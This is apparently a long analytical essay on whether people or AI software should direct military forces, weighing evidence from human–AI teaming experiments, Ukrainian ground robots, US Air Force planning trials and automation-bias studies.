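| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
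| The same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 34 results were for creative tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

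Two examples from one set of experiments show why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they managed 69%, so adding people made the result less accurate than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference across the experiments.

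In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the centaur arrangement. Choosing a target, or a gun to fire at it, is a decision between set options, the kind of task on which combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The findings therefore count against the general claim that a team led by people beats both of its members, but support the narrower claim that it does so where people are still the better judges. They don't show that minotaurs would do better, because the experiments hardly ever put the machine in charge of people.

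There are other reasons not to apply the averages directly to war. Results varied widely between experiments. The participants included students, doctors and online workers, and some studies tested them on as few as 15 images, far too few to catch the kind of rare failure Petrov faced. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents one catastrophe. The analysis also left out tasks that people or AI cannot do alone, such as running a howitzer that needs both software and a crew. And a commander may not know whether new software is better than his officers, in which case using both reduces the risk of relying on the worse one.

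Dividing the work might avoid some of the losses. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each solved the whole problem, and then the person chose between the answers. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. Those combinations beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22 on average, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be harmful. C-RAM, the gun that tracks incoming shells and waits for an operator's approval, divides its work this way.

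An operator with several uncrewed vehicles needs such a division even more, because her attention is limited. Scharre wrote in 2015 that one person could already technically control several aircraft, and that military culture was holding this back. If each aircraft needs 30 seconds of her attention and can then operate alone for two minutes, she can supervise five. But if all five meet an enemy at once, the last one waits two minutes for her. Software could decide which aircraft gets her attention first, but it would then be directing part of her work, even if she made every decision about weapons herself.

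### Whether people decide better, or ought to decide anyway

Scharre defends human direction on two grounds. The first is that people, with help from machines, decide better. The second is that people ought to make certain decisions even if they decide less well than machines would. He drew this distinction in 2023, when he asked whether humans should keep some tasks that machines could do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. It argues for this on grounds of military effectiveness, relying on the claim that people decide better than machines. It says autonomy is most useful when decisions must be fast or communications fail, which is also when AI's technical fragility is most dangerous. But it also says operators are most prone to automation bias under those conditions. If so, the law would require human involvement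 in situations where it is least likely to help.

Chess weakens this defence, and so do the experiments. Its supporters can reply that war is unlike chess, where both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise over millions of games. In war, a person may know something that is not in the machine's data, as Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably start. That description of war seems right to me, but if war differs so much from chess that the computers' eventual victory is irrelevant, Scharre can't use the earlier victories of mixed teams as evidence either.

 

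The remaining evidence is a handful of cases, such as Petrov's and the F-15E crew's, in which a person caught an error that a machine would have missed. But people tell these stories because they ended well, and nobody has counted, for comparison, the times when someone wrongly overruled a machine. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees with critics that forecasts by companies that sell weapons deserve suspicion, but he considers "stubborn techno-pessimism" no easier to defend than blind optimism.

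The claim that people ought to decide does not depend on their outperforming machines, so the chess result does not refute it. *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023), a philosopher's post from Cardiff University, warns against inferring that people have no reason to do something once a machine can do it. People still play chess, for example. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, likewise objects that debates about military AI confuse technical performance with ethical judgement.

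However, this defence can require accepting more wrongful strikes on civilians. Suppose that software would wrongly hit civilians in two of every hundred strikes, and an officer would do so in three. Keeping the officer in charge would then mean one more wrongful strike in every hundred, which anyone who favours keeping her there has to justify. DKI APCSS itself holds that commanders who abstain are not innocent if they thereby accept harm they could have foreseen and avoided.

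It is also narrower than Scharre's conclusion. It may require a person to decide whom to kill, but it gives no obvious reason for a person to decide which howitzer fires or which lorry leaves first. An army could comply with it fully and still let software direct most of its soldiers for most of the day.

### The neocentaur

William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the Army War College argue for human direction in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Their "neocentaur" extends Scharre's idea to planning and other mental work at every level, from strategy down to small units. They give three main reasons for human direction.

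- **Skill.** Staff officers who leave their thinking to AI lose practice in judgement. Barry and Wilcox cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 "knowledge workers", in which generative AI moved people's effort from gathering information to checking it, and from solving problems to fitting in the AI's answers.
- **Deference.** Under pressure, people give a machine more authority than anyone meant it to have. The authors call this "minotaur drift". One division's operations officer told them that a short-handed staff finds it easier "to edit than create".
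- **Judgement.** Commanders must decide in the face of the unknown, and the authors believe that generative AI, which learns from existing material, cannot do so.

The point about deference is the best supported, since it fits what happened to the Patriot crews, but it is also a reason to doubt that humans will keep directing a centaur team. The survey is weaker evidence because it shows a change in how office workers spend their effort, not a loss of ability. The claim about judgement is the weakest because the limits of certain models are not necessarily permanent limits of all machines. Sparrow told Scharre in 2023 that a few years earlier he would have expected AI to take 30 years to write good philosophy essays, but that ChatGPT was already writing better ones than many of his students.

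Barry and Wilcox's remedy is to match the software to the job. For calculations, such as how much time and fuel a brigade needs to reach its objective, they want "deterministic" tools, which always give the same answer to the same question. They would combine generative AI with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, and would not give some planning staffs purely generative tools for drafting plans. They report trying the model in classrooms and strategic wargames, and say that experienced wargamers validated the software, but they give no scores comparing the model with people or machines alone.

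They are also less strict than the name "neocentaur" suggests. They want leaders to avoid minotaur relationships altogether in strategy, where people decide what a war is for. At the operational and tactical levels, where staffs move units and soldiers fight, they would permit such relationships "only by deliberate fiat". They think the risk is greatest in division and corps headquarters, but they would still let a commander there choose to put a machine in charge.

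## The case for machine direction

Sparrow and Henschke expect machine direction to become common in land and naval warfare, not just the deliberate exception that Barry and Wilcox would allow. Their argument has five premises:

1. Machines do the thinking tasks of war better than robots do its physical tasks.
2. War on land and at sea needs hands and legs.
3. Civilian work already combines machine direction with human labour, in Amazon's warehouses and in long-haul trucking.
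4. Rising tempo leaves people too little time to make many decisions.
5. Forces that delegate those decisions to machines will beat forces that do not.

They conclude that armies will have a strong incentive to have machines direct people, and that the duty to protect soldiers often favours this too. They give no date, so a slow start does not refute them, but readers can check each premise against events since 2023.

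### Thinking and moving

Seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder for machines than thinking, though the founders of artificial intelligence had expected the opposite. Their grant application for the Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, proposed that a few scientists could make significant progress on language, abstraction and problem-solving in one summer. Sparrow and Henschke quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who observed that AI could do nearly everything that requires thinking but had "failed to do most of what people and animals do 'without thinking'".

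They believe that people debating military robots understate this gap because the best-known uncrewed weapons fly. An aircraft has few obstacles to avoid and nothing to pick up, whereas a soldier has to cross mud, snow and rubble, carry and position shells, build defences and clear buildings. Meanwhile, software can find enemy forces almost in real time by combining drone video, satellite images, helmet cameras and intercepted signals, a task people can't always manage.

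Choosing what to attack also takes legal and moral judgement, and Sparrow himself had written about how hard it is for autonomous weapons to recognise surrender. The 2023 article argues that the setting often makes the decision easier, because in some areas every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target, and existing AI can distinguish these from civilian objects. This is plausible for a submarine but less so for a man with a rifle in a town, and infantry encounter many such people.

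### Ground robots in Ukraine

Robots have also improved since 2023, and Ukraine's army uses them on a large scale. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the army's uncrewed ground vehicles completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The count comes from a system that gives units points for each successful mission. Units can spend these points on equipment, so they have a reason to record as many missions as possible.

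Other accounts also describe a large change, which they attribute to Russian drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine's front now*, a Ukrainian brigade commander says that even pickup trucks no longer reach forward positions. The vast majority of robot missions are therefore supply runs. The Lowy Institute quotes a colonel's estimate that robots handle 70% of front-line logistics in the 3rd Assault Brigade. The brigade reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in one month, as much as 10,000 soldiers could carry at 20 kilograms each. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps' robots evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers and carried 4,500 tons of cargo in over 18,000 missions in a year. That is about 250 kilograms a mission, roughly what a dozen soldiers could carry.

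Robots have had mixed results in combat. In the summer of 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian dugout with flying drones and ground robots until the soldiers inside surrendered. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers* relayed the brigade's statement that it had used no infantry, while Washington Monthly (2026) wrote of "almost no infantry support". The same summer, one robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). But when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, Russian drones stopped them, as Axe reported in November in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).

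People steer most of these machines. At the intersection, drones watched for Russian soldiers and relayed what they saw to a distant human operator. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) explained that remote control needs a constant link, and the enemy can jam a radio link or cut a cable. Remote control also takes a lot of people. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* concludes that robots reduce an army's losses but don't reduce the number of soldiers it needs.

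RAND added that ground robots' autonomy was mostly limited to specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, and did not extend to driving. By the end of the year this was no longer entirely true. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian robot that drives itself for almost 20 kilometres along a route soldiers have already scanned, while its crew watches for mines and drones. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a similar operation in December, which the manufacturer, Tencore, called the world's first.

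The second premise therefore needs revising. Sparrow and Henschke wrote that transporting ordnance required people, but robots now do much of the carrying. Someone still has to lift a wounded soldier who can't move onto the robot, and these missions do not include loading howitzers or searching houses. Humanoid robots might eventually do such work, since they could use stairs and tools made for people. But RAND notes that most military ground robots still run on wheels or tracks, which are simpler and cheaper, and that infantry can get past obstacles that stop these robots by climbing, jumping or wading.

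Ukraine's experience also reveals a gap in the argument. Sparrow and Henschke reason that if robots cannot manage rough ground by themselves, people will have to do the physical work. But a robot can manage rough ground without sophisticated software if a person steers it remotely. This arrangement is a centaur, in which a human directs a machine, and the weakness of autonomous robots has so far led to many of them.

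### Better robots and machine command

Better robots could weaken the forecast by leaving fewer people for machines to direct. According to the Lowy Institute, General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has argued that units that actively use ground robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry.

Sparrow and Henschke worry that a society that objects to machine command could end up making AI a better commander. It would have to invest heavily in robots that can work for long periods in rough surroundings, and the software that lets a robot cope with uncertainty on the ground may also be useful for planning operations.

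Automation can reduce the number of people on a route while giving software more of the decisions. Suppose soldiers carry ammunition to a trench along a route that software has chosen. The software directs them. If an operator instead drives a robot along the route, a person directs a machine. If the software learns to drive the robot, the operator is free to watch for mines. But if the software also decides which route the crew should scan tomorrow, it directs the crew again.

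Robots may also run out. Ukraine says it has hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that these losses force Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The numbers are uncertain, since the Ukrainian General Staff's count was only 3,213 since 2022. Ukraine is short of robots too. In August, NV reported that one corps was converting assault robots to carry supplies and that finding enough of them was its biggest challenge. As long as armies lose robots this quickly, they will probably need people who can take over the work.

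### Warehouses and trucking

In Amazon's warehouses, software determines which goods to ship, and handheld devices show workers what to collect and where. The software assigns goods to wherever workers can collect them fastest, rather than to fixed places, so nobody could find a product without it. Robots increasingly bring the goods to tables, where people lift them out and pack them. Software also assigns many long-haul truck drivers their loads and routes. Sensors monitor their speed and driving, and some systems penalise them automatically.

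These are clear cases of machine direction. The company sets the goal, but the software assigns the tasks, and refusing a task can have serious consequences. Sparrow and Henschke expect at least military stores and logistics to adopt the same arrangement. That seems likely for a depot far from the fighting.

Software has less reliable information in combat than in a warehouse. Amazon's software assigns each item's location, so it has a record of where everything is, and nobody is trying to feed it false data. A soldier at the front may see things that no sensor has reported. Front-line supply should have been one of the easier military jobs to organise on Amazon's model, with software directing human workers, but in Ukraine robots are replacing the people who carry the supplies.

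The same could happen in trucking. RAND mentions that driverless Waymo taxis had begun driving around London before their public launch. If lorries also become driverless, there will be no drivers left to direct. The civilian cases show that organisations will put people under a machine's direction when it is profitable, and that the workers largely comply, but they are weaker evidence that the arrangement will last.

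### Tempo

Thomas Adams made the argument about tempo in his 2001 article "Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decision-making". As Sparrow and Henschke summarise it, AI speeds up battle and leaves people less time to decide, so militaries may have little choice but to hand many decisions to machines. They infer that minotaurs will beat centaurs, because a force that waits for a person's decision will act later than one that does not.

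The extreme case is sometimes called the "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that small areas of war had already reached it. His example was the automatic mode that warships' air defences have had since at least the 1980s. He expects such areas to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight along a whole front. People might then act like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in each play.

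Scharre also explained why an army might accept this against its wishes. He quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but were faster. In financial markets, trading programs react within milliseconds, and their interactions have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can suspend trading when that happens. Scharre fears a "flash war" because nobody can call a similar halt in combat. Even so, he thinks militaries can choose how they use the technology, and that finding the best way to use it matters more than having it first.

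The premise that war needs people to do physical work weakens the argument from tempo, because the team can act only as fast as those people can. Suppose a human staff needs 20 minutes to plan an attack and software needs one. If an artillery battery can fire three minutes after it gets the order, the software cuts the total from 23 minutes to four. If a platoon must first walk for two hours, the total falls only from 140 minutes to 121. Tempo is therefore a strong reason to let machines direct missiles, a fairly strong reason to let them direct gun crews, and a weak reason to let them direct soldiers on foot. Software could still help the platoon by handling the complexity of coordinating it with many other units, but that advantage is separate from speed.

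### Experiments with AI battle plans

The US Air Force has compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each brings together battle managers, who coordinate aircraft and other forces, and companies that build software for them. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

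In the second experiment, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Programs from two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Their accuracy was "on par with human performance", although the developers had only two weeks to work on them. One program's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

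The mistakes could be hard to spot. An officer quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* said the software might choose the wrong sensor for the weather, but it did not propose anything as absurd as sending tanks on air missions. He expected that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". He also told Breaking Defense (2025) that a two-week sprint left no time to build in all the checks.

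In the third experiment, the software had the harder task of producing whole courses of action, which set out what forces to send and by what route, taking account of risk, fuel and time. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software did this in under a minute and that 97% of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the office behind the series, told the Air Force that his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning confident but false outputs. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast with other recent tests.

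These results strongly support the first premise, at least for planning problems of this kind. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the best software against typical human performance. Trained people also produced unusable plans half the time, which is surprising and may mean that the problems were unlike their normal work or that the time limit was unusually tight. A force with a viable plan can still lose to an enemy with a better one, so the experiments do not test whether forces that delegate will win.

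The people in DASH were supposed to direct the software by choosing among its plans. But one program produced 6,000 solutions in an hour, and someone who spent only ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to look at them all. In practice, the software has to select the few options the person sees, and the result depends more on its ranking as the number of options grows.

The latest DASH experiment ended in September 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Space Force officer led a crew working with Air Force battle managers, to see whether the two services face the same difficulties in making decisions. The Air Force researcher who leads the series said they do, and that well-designed software could free up operators' attention in both.

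### An AI general

In 2023, Sparrow and Henschke thought an AI general was "not yet feasible" because military simulations do not represent weapons, units, terrain and local populations accurately enough for what an AI learns in them to hold in a real war. AI excels at games because it can play them repeatedly and learn from the results. In their view, it would already command better than people if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen.

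Part of this obstacle has since become less important. The software in DASH made usable plans for a limited problem without a perfect simulation of a war. Language models can also learn about war from what people have written about it, without training on thousands of simulated campaigns. Software could therefore now do much of a general staff's routine planning.

Nobody can yet test whether a machine is good at commanding a whole campaign. An army can test a planning tool by giving it 20 problems and counting the valid answers, but to learn whether an AI general would win a war, it needs either a war or a simulation it has good reason to trust. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports that a senior Air Force official expects AI to transform wargames in the coming years. The condition that Sparrow and Henschke set has not been met yet, but it may eventually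 be met if the official is right.

### Lacey's stronger claim

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI will control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030. He says any country that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on the loop, "will lose".

Lacey starts from the recent American campaign against Iran. He says the Maven system made targeting five times faster, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude sped it up a further ten times. This allowed strikes on more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He then assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means models that match or surpass people at every cognitive task and continually improve themselves. In his scenario, millions of AI agents would direct swarms of drones. If a swarm of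 10,000 lost 1,000 at its first target, one agent would reassign some of the rest, and agents with more authority could bring in drones from elsewhere. If a force paused for a person to decide, its units would be "shattered".

The campaign in Iran is good evidence that AI can raise tempo, but people were still involved. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* draws the lesson that human analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations. The campaign therefore shows how fast a force that includes people can be, but it doesn't show that such a force would lose to one directed by machines.

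Lacey is also inconsistent about what his argument requires. He first says that AI must reach AGI for his claims to be true, but later says that it would make little difference to military planners if AGI never came. He reasons that war is a matter of attrition and that American forces have plenty of recorded exercises and simulations from which to train specialised AI. Training on these might produce very good targeting software, but it does not follow that the software would redesign itself during a battle, as it does in his scenario.

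His own concessions weaken the prediction further. He accepts that the loser of the first battle may refuse to give up, that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and that AI may fail in situations outside its training data. Soldiers would then have to fight on the ground. If the opening battle may not decide the war, a country that fought that battle more slowly could still win the war.

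The machines in Lacey's opening battle direct other machines, so it is not really a battle between minotaurs. People would take orders from AI mainly in the ground war that follows, where human speed limits the team's speed. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* similarly describes a battlefield that may become "untenable for natural-born human cognition, survivability, and capability". If people could not survive there, machines would have no people to direct.

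### Data, deception and aims

In 2022, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made a general argument against such forecasts. They describe AI as a technology for making predictions easily. A decision also requires good data and judgement about which outcomes one wants. Both become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and people have to supply the judgement.

Some military data are plentiful. War Room's *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare* describes a Ukrainian organisation that has collected two million hours of battlefield video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Developers can use the video to teach software to spot targets. Data on how campaigns begin and end are much scarcer, and Scharre asks what training data one could use for a surprise attack. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a computer system, VRYAN, to predict such an attack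 from signs such as the size of American blood banks. Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to file reports even when they had learned nothing, which made much of the system's data worthless. Lacey's recorded exercises and simulations would avoid that problem, but an AI trained on them would learn any mistakes the armed forces had made about how a real enemy behaves.

An enemy can also falsify data or avoid producing any. War Room cites al-Qaeda, which switched to paper and couriers to evade American eavesdropping, and Hezbollah, which hid launch sites from Israeli aircraft under fire-suppression blankets. However, both deceived forces under human command, so the examples show the danger of depending on sensors but do not show that people are harder to fool than machines. The greater danger with machine command may be that a single trick misdirects every unit at once, if the same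 program directs them all.

Better data would not remove the objection about aims. In Lacey's scenario, AI agents might respond to heavy losses by abandoning operations in the Taiwan Strait and looking for better opportunities elsewhere, which would be a decision about what the war is for. Lacey's answer is the "commander's intent", a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages that staff officers and AI would prepare together and update as circumstances changed. It would be the last order a person gave, and it would have to spell out every moral limit that past commanders could leave to their subordinates' judgement. But officers writing it in peacetime could not foresee every choice the war would present, and nobody would have time to ask them once the war began.

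Anthony King, who has written a book on AI and war, says people will continue to make the final decision. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he concludes that a command system without a person on the loop "is just not a possibility". Software can already fire some weapons without approval, so his conclusion is too strong as a claim about technology, though it is more convincing as a claim about who will choose a war's aims. King, Goldfarb and Lindsay could all be right that people will choose those aims, but that would not refute Sparrow and Henschke, who also expect civilian leaders to set an AI general's objectives.

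### Air, sea and infantry

The forecast is weakest for air warfare, as Sparrow and Henschke more or less concede by limiting it to certain kinds of warfare. Aircraft can fly without anyone on board, so a machine that plans an air battle does not need human pilots to carry out the plan. Some pilots will still do so for as long as air forces fly crewed jets. A battle manager who passes on the software's plan unchanged would be relaying a machine's directions to those pilots. Software could also schedule the work of ground crews, much as it schedules the work of warehouse staff.

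Undersea warfare favours autonomy more than machine direction of people. Radio waves hardly penetrate sea water, so nobody ashore can steer an uncrewed submarine the way Ukrainian operators steer ground robots. It has to follow instructions given before it left port or operate autonomously. On a crewed submarine, software could set the course and rank possible targets while sailors load torpedoes and maintain the engines. But the captain often has hours to decide on the next move, and so has time to disagree with the software.

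Surface ships fit the forecast better. Sparrow and Henschke write that existing or near-future AI could choose routes, control air defences and rank targets, but that people will be needed to load weapons and service engines for the foreseeable future. A crew also has very little time to respond to an incoming missile. Even so, Scharre notes that navies have rarely used their automatic modes in conflict. Small uncrewed boats may also take over some of the fighting. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on such boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

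Infantry will need human bodies longer than any other part of a force, but it is also the hardest part to direct in detail. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and in 2022 it asked companies about adding target detection, tactical predictions and a "digital battlefield assistant". Sparrow and Henschke expect soldiers eventually to spend most of their time pursuing goals that such an assistant sets. Software with a view of the whole battle might well be better at choosing which building a squad should clear. But once the squad is inside, the drones overhead can't see behind the next door, so the soldiers have to work out how to clear the building themselves.

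## When a machine's advice works as an order

In 2022 the US Army asked companies about a "digital battlefield assistant." It would have no rank, so its messages to soldiers would formally be advice. Suppose it draws a red box around a man in a doorway and labels him hostile, but the soldier wearing the headset thinks he is a civilian. The label can still determine what she does, for psychological, epistemic or institutional reasons.

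Psychologically, automation bias inclines people to defer, and a tired soldier under fire has little energy to question a red box.

The epistemic reason to defer is that the machine may have better information. The software might have followed the man by drone for an hour before he reached the doorway. Deferring would then be sensible, not a bias. But the soldier cannot see the drone video, so she cannot tell whether the drone followed the right man.

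The institutional reason is that her army may make her justify a refusal. If she shoots and is wrong, she can point to the label, but if she holds fire and the man kills someone in her squad, she will have to explain why she ignored it.

Each of these needs a different remedy. Training may teach the soldier to question the label, but it won't give her the drone video, and the video won't help much if she expects to be punished for refusing.

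*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about military software should specify whether a system is advisory, recommendatory or executory. That would make the debates clearer, but an advisory system can gain authority in practice without any change to its design. The same problem affects the distinction that David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, drew for Task & Purpose between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it.

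### The Army's headsets

No soldier has such an assistant yet. The Army's first attempt at the headset was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), based on Microsoft's HoloLens 2. According to Halldale's *The Week that SBMC Industry Teams Began Forming Up*, Microsoft won a ten-year production deal worth $22 billion, but the programme had technical problems and other missteps. The Army cancelled a planned April 2025 test of the latest version. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS.

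Its successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is meant to give soldiers displays that combine augmented reality, night vision and AI with command-and-control functions and connect to drones. The Army first chose a team led by Anduril and a startup called Rivet to build prototypes, and in March 2026 it gave Elbit America a $120.5 million contract. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that Anduril had recently delivered headsets for testing. Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On* reports that Anduril's founder told reporters deliveries could reach "hundreds of units" in 2027.

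Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent, which in turn commands robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Formally this is a centaur, but the agent would also have to choose which of the drones' findings to show the soldier, and she can only give orders about things she knows of.

Elbit's announcement, reprinted in Soldier Systems Daily's *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract* (2026), promises soldiers who "decide in milliseconds, and act with absolute certainty". This is advertising, not a specification, but at that speed a soldier could not refuse the machine's advice. People need about a fifth of a second just to react to a light, so any decision made in milliseconds about whether a man in a doorway is an enemy would be the software's.

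### Experiments on deference

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how readily people change their minds about killing. More than 500 people took part in two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer.

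The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with people, they reversed their judgement in most cases, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, which suggests that a voice or a symbol in a headset could have a similar effect.

The participants were right about 70% of the time before the robot gave its advice. Because the robot disagreed at random, it was right in only about 30% of the disagreements, those in which the person had made a mistake, so the participants would have done better to ignore it. But they had only glimpsed the pictures and did not know how unreliable the robot was. They were also not soldiers with months of practice on the system. The experiments show how people treat confident advice from a machine of unknown quality, and a soldier who has just received new software is in roughly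 the same position.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was greatest among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave them more deferential to AI than no course would. However, the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who knew a lot may have differed in other ways too.

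In a third experiment, described in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (2015), Matthew Gombolay and colleagues had two people and a robot assemble kits together. A person assigned all the tasks in one condition, the robot did in another, and the person and the robot shared the job in a third. The robot scheduled the work better than people did, and participants preferred to hand control to it. When participants made the schedule, they tended to give themselves too much of the work if one of their teammates was a robot.

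This is the best experimental evidence that people will willingly accept a machine's direction, but the conditions were favourable. The robot was better at scheduling, everybody wanted the same result, and no assignment was dangerous. The finding applies more readily to work in an ammunition depot than to a soldier whose headset directs her across an open field.

More recent writing on officers often gives higher or broader figures with less detail. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. That is close to Holbrook's result, but the rate must depend on how hard the task is and how obvious the error is, so one cannot apply it to soldiers as a constant.

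Controlled evidence from soldiers in realistic conditions is much harder to find. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the usual tests of AI models reveal little about what happens in a hurried, hierarchical setting such as a military operation, because they do not adequately assess how people use the models under stress. It adds that many language models are optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage users to defer to them.

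### Ignoring good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, or fail to act on accurate information from it. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The warship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. They misread or overlooked the system's data, which is not quite the same as distrusting it.

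Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found a more deliberate kind of rejection in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The algorithm's mistakes seem to have put them off more than a person's did. A soldier whose headset once labelled a farmer as a gunman might likewise ignore its next hundred labels, even if most were right.

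An army therefore has to teach soldiers when the machine is more likely to be right than they are, rather than simply train them to be sceptical.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose that the headset labels people correctly 95% of the time and that the soldier judges them correctly 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, and hostile and harmless people are equally common. In 1,000 encounters, one would expect these results:

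- Both are right 760 times (0.95 × 0.80).
- The machine is right and the soldier wrong 190 times (0.95 × 0.20).
- The soldier is right and the machine wrong 40 times (0.05 × 0.80).
- Both are wrong 10 times (0.05 × 0.20).

They disagree 230 times, and the machine is right in 190 of these cases, or about 83%. If the soldier only wants to know who is probably right, she should believe the machine.

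Now suppose the unit moves to a city where the software has never been tested, and its reliability falls to 70%. The machine is then right and the soldier wrong 140 times, while the reverse happens 240 times, so the machine is right in only 37% of their disagreements. The soldier is more likely to be right when they disagree once the software's reliability drops below her own 80%, but her display may look the same when that happens. If she kept deferring to the software because doing so had worked well elsewhere, she would be wrong in most of their disagreements.

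Even at 95%, whether she should fire depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on whether she believes the machine. Suppose shooting a harmless person is ten times as bad as failing to shoot a hostile one. If *p* is the probability that the man is hostile, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − *p*) if she fires and *p* if she doesn't. Firing has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 91%.

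If the soldier had no opinion, the label would make her 95% confident that the man is a threat, which is enough to fire. If she thinks he is harmless, her confidence should fall to 83%, below the level needed to fire. Her doubt should therefore stop the shot, even though she is usually wrong when she disagrees with the label. This is a strong reason to keep an independent human judgement, and it holds even if people are less accurate than machines.

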